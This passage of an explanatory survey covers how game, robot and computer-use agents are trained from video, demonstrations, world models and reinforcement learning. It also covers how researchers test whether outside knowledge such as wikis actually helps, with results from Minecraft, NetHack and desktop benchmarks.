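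If ρ was too high, the agent couldn't improve, and if it was too low, the agent forgot. The team started at 0.2 and multiplied ρ by 0.9995 after each of about 4,000 rounds of training, so it ended near 0.03. By then the agent could depart from human habits where doing so earned more reward.

The penalty also changes how the agent explores. Reinforcement learning often includes a bonus for randomness, which pushes an agent that has no useful reward yet towards pressing every button equally often. With the KL penalty, that agent instead acts as people usually do, so it keeps holding down the attack button in front of a tree.

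To test the penalty, the team removed it and started again from the early-game policy. Progress stalled after about 100,000 episodes, and the agent obtained only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, which it could already make before practice. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because this run also used a learning rate about seven times lower. But that rate was the best of five the team tried, and at the standard rate the agent didn't even learn to collect logs.

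Wołczyk and colleagues started with a NetHack policy that had been cloned from a rule-based program and scored about 5,000 points. Ordinary fine-tuning made it worse, while fine-tuning with a KL penalty like VPT's raised the score to over 10,000. The same penalty failed completely in Montezuma's Revenge and a set of robot-arm tasks. The pretrained policies there had never practised the opening stages, so the penalty held the agents to useless behaviour in them. Storing situations from pretraining and applying the penalty only to those worked better. On a four-stage robot task, this gave 80% success, while ordinary fine-tuning did no better than training from scratch. A policy pretrained on video could use the same method, since its developers already have the footage.

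The penalty doesn't help if the reward itself is wrong, as it was in the drawer experiments with Robometer.

### Practising many tasks instead of one

VPT's agent became good at obtaining one fixed sequence of items. In *Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents*, Cai, Mu and colleagues (2025) trained a Minecraft agent on about 100,000 different tasks. Each task gives the agent a picture of the target, taken from another viewpoint with the object outlined, and an action to perform on it, such as breaking it or shooting it with a bow. A program generates the tasks by picking random places and objects, and the simulator checks whether the agent succeeded.

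Cai and colleagues' agent first learned by imitation, from recorded play rather than web video. Practice then raised its average success rate from 7% to 28%, and its success at archery from under 1% to 28%. Removing the KL penalty made the agent's performance collapse, and agents without pretraining failed. Practising at three distances at once worked better than practising only at the longest distance, even though the agent then spent only a third of its time on the hardest tasks.

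Some of the improvement carried over to other simulated worlds and to a small robot car. Practice in Minecraft raised the car's success at finding a ball by up to 41%, but the car still sometimes hit obstacles and often failed to reach distant targets.

### Practising inside a learned copy of the game

VPT's practice needed tens of thousands of processors running Minecraft, and practice on that scale is not possible with robots or live websites. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained their agent, Dreamer 4, without using the real game. It learned from 2,541 hours of the contractor recordings that Baker and colleagues had released.

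The team first trained a world model on gameplay recordings to predict the next frame, in compressed form, from earlier frames and the player's action. They then added a policy network that chooses actions and a reward network that predicts rewards, and trained both on the same recordings, which note when players obtained items. Finally, the policy practised inside the world model. Each imagined attempt starts from a moment in a real recording. The policy picks actions, the world model generates the results and the reward network scores them. Another network estimates the rewards that would come after the attempt ends.

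In this last stage, the team used a KL penalty with the two policies swapped:

$$\beta\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid o)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid o)}{\pi_{\text{prior}}(a\mid o)}$$

This version penalizes the agent heavily for doing something the frozen policy almost never does, but only lightly when it stops doing something. In the furnace example, the penalty for never opening the furnace again would be only 0.01. Hafner and colleagues chose this version to keep the policy within reasonable behaviour. That seems especially important inside a world model, which is likely to be least accurate for actions that no player in the recordings took.

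In 1,000 hour-long games, the agent made a stone pickaxe over 90% of the time and an iron pickaxe 29% of the time, and it found diamonds 0.7% of the time. No earlier agent had found diamonds without playing the game during training. A policy that started from Gemma 3, Google's open vision-language model, and cloned the same recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. The advantage of imagined practice over cloning grew with the difficulty of the item. VPT did much better on diamonds, finding them in 20% of games a sixth as long, but it had practiced in the real game. DreamerV3, an earlier agent in the same series, introduced in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), also did better in that every one of its training runs found diamonds, but it needed up to 100 million steps in the real game.

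Hafner and colleagues report beating VPT's cloned policy with 100 times less data. They count 270,000 hours of video for VPT, the total before filtering, but Baker and colleagues trained VPT on 70,000, so the ratio is closer to 28.

A person who tried 16 tasks inside the world model, such as building a wall or riding a boat, succeeded at 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. But the model keeps only 9.6 seconds of the past, and items in the inventory sometimes change or blur. Finding a diamond takes a person about 20 minutes, so the agent can't practice anything close to a whole game in one consistent stretch.

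Dreamer 4 did not use web video, but one experiment suggests that it could learn from it. The team trained world models on all 2,541 hours of recordings while hiding most of the recorded actions. With actions for only 100 hours, the model's predictions achieved 85% of the accuracy gain from full labels on one measure of image quality, and all of it on another. In a second test, the model had actions only for the game's ordinary landscape, plus unlabelled footage of two stranger regions, one of them full of lava. It still achieved 76% and 80% of the full gain in those regions. However, the recordings all came from the same version of the game and had none of the overlays and edits found in YouTube video. The policy and reward networks also still need labelled play.

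### Correcting a robot's failures with human video

A robot's failed attempt shows what went wrong but not what would have worked. *Learning from Failure* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; previously titled *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models*) uses human video to supply the missing information. In effect, the models trained on this video take the place of the expert in DAgger.

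They pretrained three networks on about a million samples of people handling objects: a policy, a world model and a value model that estimates how close a scene is to success. The networks describe each action by the wrist's position and angle and how far the hand is closed, a description that also works for a gripper. The robot then spent three hours practicing simple interactions on its own, such as closing a drawer, so that the world and value models could adjust to its body. For each task, people also steered the robot through 25 demonstrations.

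The robot then made 20 attempts at the task. For moments in the failed attempts, the program does the following:

1. It looks for a moment in a successful attempt that has similar estimated progress and looks alike. If it finds none that is close enough, it makes no correction.
2. The policy generates several possible movements, each a blend of what it would do now and what it would do in the successful moment.
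3. The world model predicts where each movement would lead, and the value model scores the results.
4. The best-scoring movement replaces the one that failed, and the policy trains on the corrected record.

On five tasks with a mobile robot, such as putting socks in a drawer, success rose from 41.3% (31 of 75 test attempts) to 76.0% after one round of 20 practice attempts and to 85.3% (64 of 75) after two rounds. Across these and two tasks on a different robot arm, average success rose from 40% to 81%.

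The corrections account for about half of the gain. Training the policy on the same attempts without them gave 62.7%. Choosing corrections at random from the proposed movements lowered this to 52.0%, so the result depends on the value model ranking the proposals well. The team checked this by putting the robot back into 30 failed situations and trying three of the proposals in each. The top-ranked movement led to recovery 19 times, the middle one 10 times and the lowest-ranked once.

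Human video contributed a lot to final success, which was 52.0% without it and 60.0% with half of it. Pretraining on the same amount of data from remotely steered robots instead gave 61.3%. When Chen and colleagues combined the robot-pretrained policy with world and value models pretrained on human video, success was 69.3%, so the video helped with the corrections as well as the starting policy. They suggest human video helps more because it covers more kinds of objects and homes, but the two datasets also differ in viewpoint and tasks.

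The footage came from three research collections, including the EgoDex headset recordings, not from the web. People still had to reset the scene after each attempt and mark whether it had succeeded. The method works best on small errors. It produced usable corrections for all 14 failures in which the gripper was only slightly off, but for only 10 of the 15 larger, still recoverable ones. In eight failures the task had become impossible to complete, yet 18% of the frames after the error passed the program's checks. These false corrections made up about 7% of all corrections used in training.

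### Practice in 2026 mostly starts from other demonstrations

No published 2026 project appears to repeat VPT's whole sequence, from web video to large-scale reinforcement learning, in a game or on a computer desktop. Magne and colleagues trained NitroGen by behavioral cloning, and Standard Intelligence describes similar training for FDM-1. Imitation followed by practice is common, but the imitation data usually comes from sources other than web video.

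In *Apprentice* (2026), the agent first clones programs that read a game's internal state and choose the best key press or mouse movement. It then plays for itself while the same programs supply the right action in whatever situations it reaches. This is DAgger with an expert that is always available, alongside reinforcement learning. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) uses demonstrations from a large language model to train a network less than a tenth its size. When the small network practises, its reward is the game's own score, and the training program compares each attempt with the average of other attempts at the same game. The agents in *Player-1* (2026) practise in artificial games built around common control skills, and also improved on games outside the training set.

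These sources have an advantage over YouTube because nobody has to infer the actions. But unlike web video, they require a program or model that can already do the task.

Practice has improved desktop agents less than it improved Minecraft agents. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes agents in three sizes that first learned from verified demonstrations and then practised on about 2,000 desktop and web tasks. Practice raised their success on OSWorld-Verified by 2.0 to 2.9 points. Good demonstrations of similar tasks may have left less to gain from practice than VPT's loosely relevant video did. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports a much larger improvement, from 73.3% for the general-purpose Qwen3.7 to 86.2%, with tens of thousands of simulated computers running at once. That improvement reflects the agent's entire training, so it doesn't show how much came from practice.

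Desktop practice also needs something to judge success, and writing a checking script for every task is slow. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) used a vision-language model as the judge and corrected the reward for the judge's error rate. Success rose by 12.6 points on average over the untrained agent, 5.1 points more than with the judge's raw verdicts. As an illustration of such a correction, suppose a judge accepts 90% of successes and 20% of failures. If each verdict is scored 1 or 0, subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 0.7 gives a reward that averages 1 for successes and 0 for failures. But this treats all failures alike, so if the judge accepts one kind far more often than the rest, as Robometer did with the wrong drawer, that kind is still overrated and practice can make it more common.

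## Testing whether the outside knowledge helped

An agent that has learned from videos or looked things up on a wiki may succeed for other reasons. It may have a larger network or easier controls than the agent it beats, or its language model may have memorised the wiki in training. To separate these explanations, researchers can remove the source, replace it with a wrong one, measure what the model remembers without it, and test the agent on a game it hasn't trained on. Most of the projects described so far removed the source, and few did much more.

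### Taking the source away

The basic check compares two copies of an agent, one with the outside knowledge and one without it. Both need the same network, other data and computing time, as in the from-scratch comparison that Magne and colleagues ran for NitroGen. Otherwise, extra training of any kind might have produced the same gain.

The agents being compared must also have the same memory system. In *AutoMem* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a language model with 32 billion parameters played Crafter while keeping notes in files. A stronger model read records of the games and rewrote the player's note-keeping code, prompts and file formats. The player's share of Crafter's achievements rose from 25.0% to 47.3%, though its weights stayed the same. A team that added a wiki and a better note-keeping system at the same time could easily credit the wiki with a gain that came from the notes.

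Extra attempts can have a similar effect. In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the agent has to work out. The model averaged 41.2% over single attempts and 60.1% when they counted the best of five. To show that a guide helped, an agent that gets the guide and five attempts therefore has to beat the best of five attempts without it.

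Small gains are also hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose an agent completes 47% of tasks without tutorials and 50% with them. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, a team needs about 4,300 independent attempts with each version, but OSWorld has only 369 tasks. Running both versions on the same tasks lowers the number needed, but a gain of two or three points from one run through the benchmark is still weak evidence.

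### Replacing it with a wrong page

An agent can ignore a wiki page in its prompt. To test whether the agent uses the page, a developer can change the page, the game or both. For example, the developer could edit Minecraft so that a furnace takes eight planks instead of eight cobblestones, and write a second version of the page to match.

| Game | Page | Agent that follows the page | Agent that relies on memory |
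|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Makes a furnace | Makes a furnace |
| Original | Altered | Fails | Makes a furnace |
| Altered | Altered | Makes a furnace | Fails |
| Altered | Original | Fails | Fails |

Most experiments use only the original game and the original page, where an agent that uses the page looks the same as one that relies on memory. If the score doesn't change when the page is made wrong, the agent probably wasn't using the page. It may also have tried the page's recipe, failed, and fallen back on the one it remembered, so the developer should record which recipe it tries first. RTFM avoids the problem of remembered recipes by drawing new rules for every round.

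Another error is to credit a source's content with gains that come from a bigger network or a longer prompt. Testing the agent with scrambled or irrelevant text reveals this. In the Civilization experiments, the manual with its words shuffled produced about half the gain that the intact manual did.

### Testing the model's memory

A language model may have been trained on the wiki. Testing it without the page measures what it can do from memory, and the change in score when the page is added measures how much the page helps. In Minecraft, GPT-3.5 needed the wiki much less to make a stone pickaxe than to get a diamond.

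Closed-book baselines go out of date. GPT-4 scored almost nothing in Crafter without the game's research paper, but current models have presumably trained on that paper and many later ones about the game, so the same experiment would now show the paper's effect much less clearly. Changing the game's rules is more reliable than telling a model to ignore what it remembers, which is unlikely to help.

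Models can also memorise the test itself, such as the solution to a particular level. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) guards against this by using six games that generate their levels at random, so an agent is unlikely to meet the same level twice. This prevents a model from recalling a map, but not from recalling a game's rules, which stay the same from one playthrough to the next and are what a wiki teaches.

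For puzzle games with fixed levels, researchers need to check directly whether a model already knows the solutions. In *Gemini 3.7 Flash, Grok 4.6, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro*, Migdał (2026) tested recent models on Baba Is You. Players post solutions to the game online, but Migdał found no sign that the models knew them.

### Moving to a game the agent hasn't trained on

A policy may have learned little beyond one game's controls and scenery. Testing it on a game or program left out of training reveals this. Testing it only on left-out levels of the same game is a weaker check because, as Luo and colleagues point out in their survey of AI for games, a different game can also change what the actions do and the player's goal.

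*Think Offline, Act in Real Time* trained a small controller on 395 browser games and tested it on 170 tasks from 34 other games, where it averaged 30.9% progress. A larger language model that wrote a program to play each game, and revised it between attempts, reached 47.8%. The comparison favours the program because its score is the best of up to eight attempts, while the controller played once.

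The controller wasn't trained on the test games, but the training data of the language models it builds on probably covered them. The games include Snake, and many programs that play Snake are on the web. A game is new to the whole system only if the language models' training data didn't cover it either.

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to this, since its games are unfamiliar and have no instructions. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with software that carries forward the model's own notes, and 99.9% with software that also preserves its reasoning between requests. A strong model can now learn some games without a guide, so a guide has less to add. Because the two setups differ by 37 points, a careless choice of baseline could greatly distort a comparison.

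### Knowing the rules of NetHack and breaking them

All of these checks measure play, because a model's answers to questions about a game are a poor guide to how well it plays. Paglieri and colleagues asked seven language models five questions about NetHack, such as whether eating rotten food has consequences and what happens when a player climbs the stairs on the first level (the game ends immediately). They then checked whether the models avoided these mistakes when they played.

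All seven models recognised that they should avoid rotten food, but five ate it anyway. Paglieri and colleagues call this a "knowing-doing" gap. Leaving the dungeon by the stairs is weaker evidence of the gap. Six of the seven models did this, but only two of those six had recognised it as a mistake, so most of these failures look like ignorance.

The rule about food is also hard to apply because NetHack doesn't display how old a corpse is. A player has to remember when the monster died, and these agents kept only their last 16 observations. That may explain some of the deaths, but not why models died of overeating when their instructions advised against it. A wiki page in the prompt would be the same kind of advice, so it may not fix this sort of failure.

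BALROG scores NetHack by how far the agent gets:

$$\text{progress}=\max\big(P(\text{win}\mid d),\;P(\text{win}\mid e)\big)$$

Here d is the deepest dungeon level the agent reached and e its highest experience level, which rises mainly with fighting. Each P is the share of human players in a large collection of recorded games who went on to win after getting that far. The best model in 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 1.57%. Its actual chance of winning was probably far lower, since an agent can hurry down the stairs without the equipment a human would have at that depth.

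### NetHack in 2026

Progress since then has been fast, but published results mix averages with best games.

| Agent | NetHack progress | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (2024) | 1.6% | Average of five games |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8% | Average of five games |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.6% | Best of five games |
| GPT-5.6 with a searchable log | 25.7% | Best first game in ten runs |
| GPT-5.6 with a searchable log | 40.8% | Best game in ten runs of five games each |

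The Gemini figure has a standard error of 3.2 points, so even the averages are rough. In the last two rows, Fox and colleagues gave the agent a log of everything it had done, which it could search by writing code. After five games in a row, its best score averaged 24.5%, compared with 13.5% for the same agent without the log. The five games in each run used the same random seed, so part of the gain may come from learning one dungeon's layout.

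*An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra later won the game on its third attempt, on 21 September 2026, after 37,140 turns. Astra wrote the software that connected it to the game and played open-book, with access even to NetHack's source code. The win shows that a language model can use what it knows about NetHack to complete the game. Measuring how much the reading helped would take many more games, both with and without it.

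Results elsewhere are uneven. Chen (2026) reports in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* that the best models win at least 90% of games at this card game's easiest setting and at most 20% at its hardest. Tom's Hardware reports in *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* that GPT-6 Astra got further than any other AI system in a 141-hour Minecraft test, but spent several hours farming potatoes after a monster blew it up.

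### Diamonds without human data

DreamerV3, published in *Nature* in 2025, is the best evidence that an agent can do without human recordings. It learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, and every training run succeeded within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of game time. Luo and colleagues note that it used the same training configuration for more than 150 tasks, although it learned a separate model and policy for each. VPT's agent needed eight years of video and 22 years of practice. At face value, the video seems not to have been worth the effort.

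DreamerV3 had simpler controls than VPT's agent, however. It chose from about 25 actions, and crafting an item took only one. VPT's agent had to open a menu and drag the ingredients into place with the mouse, and at every step it chose from about a million combinations of keys and mouse movements.

DreamerV3's version of Minecraft also made blocks break much faster. If a log breaks after one press instead of sixty, an agent that attacks half the time gets it in two tries on average. It no longer needs sixty presses in a row, the requirement that made VPT's pretraining so valuable. Human knowledge entered through DreamerV3's reward too, which gave a point for each of twelve items on the way to a diamond, an order that somebody took from the game's recipes.

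DreamerV3 therefore shows that trial and error is enough with these controls and this reward. Baker and colleagues found that trial and error failed with a human player's controls, but they used a different learning algorithm. There appears to be no published run of DreamerV3 with VPT's controls, or of a video-pretrained agent with DreamerV3's controls. Either would make the comparison much fairer.

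*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of controls more cleanly, using the game NetHack. The study had 14 language models play with the game's basic commands and again with 78 ready-made skills, such as exploring a level or fighting a nearby monster. Average progress rose from 0.69% with the commands to 1.98% with the skills. GPT-5 reached the fourth dungeon level in 84% of games with the skills and 3% without. When two smaller models were trained with rewards, their dungeon depth improved 7.2 times as much with the skills for the same number of training updates. The skills are a form of outside knowledge, because programmers wrote into them how to explore and fight.

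### Video hours per labelled hour

Researchers who infer actions from video often stress how little labelled data they need. A rough measure of this is the hours of video divided by the hours of recorded human input used to train the labelling model.

| Project | Video | Recorded input for the labeller | Video hours per recorded hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | 70,000 hours | 1,962 hours | 36 |
| VideoAgentTrek | 7,400 hours | 154 hours | 48 |
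| FDM-1 | 11 million hours | 40,000 hours | 275 |
| NitroGen | 40,000 hours | None | No ratio |

The FDM-1 figure counts the company's whole collection, although the model trained on only part of it. NitroGen has no ratio because its labeller trained on synthetic images, but in a sense the players did the labelling by displaying their inputs.

A high ratio of internet video to recorded play doesn't mean a better method, since it depends on how much recorded play a team chose to pay for. VPT's ratio would have been 700 with only the 100 hours of recorded play that turned out to be enough for simple items. Its full wage bill of about $40,000 comes to 57 cents per hour of video, while paying contractors $20 an hour to record 70,000 hours of play would have cost $1.4 million. These figures exclude computing, and training the policy alone took about 155,000 processor-hours.

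The ratio also doesn't account for the quality of the labels, and about a third of VideoAgentTrek's may be wrong. It doesn't measure how much recorded play the video replaces either, but NitroGen's results on the roguelike it had not trained on allow a rough estimate. By interpolation, a network trained from scratch would have needed about 90 hours of play from that game to match what the pretrained policy did with 60. Pretraining on 40,000 hours of video therefore replaced roughly 30 hours of play in that game. When the pretrained policy had 120 hours of play, the same calculation gives about 50 hours replaced. A developer who wants an agent for one game would do better to record the extra play, while pretraining makes more sense for someone who can reuse the policy across hundreds of games.
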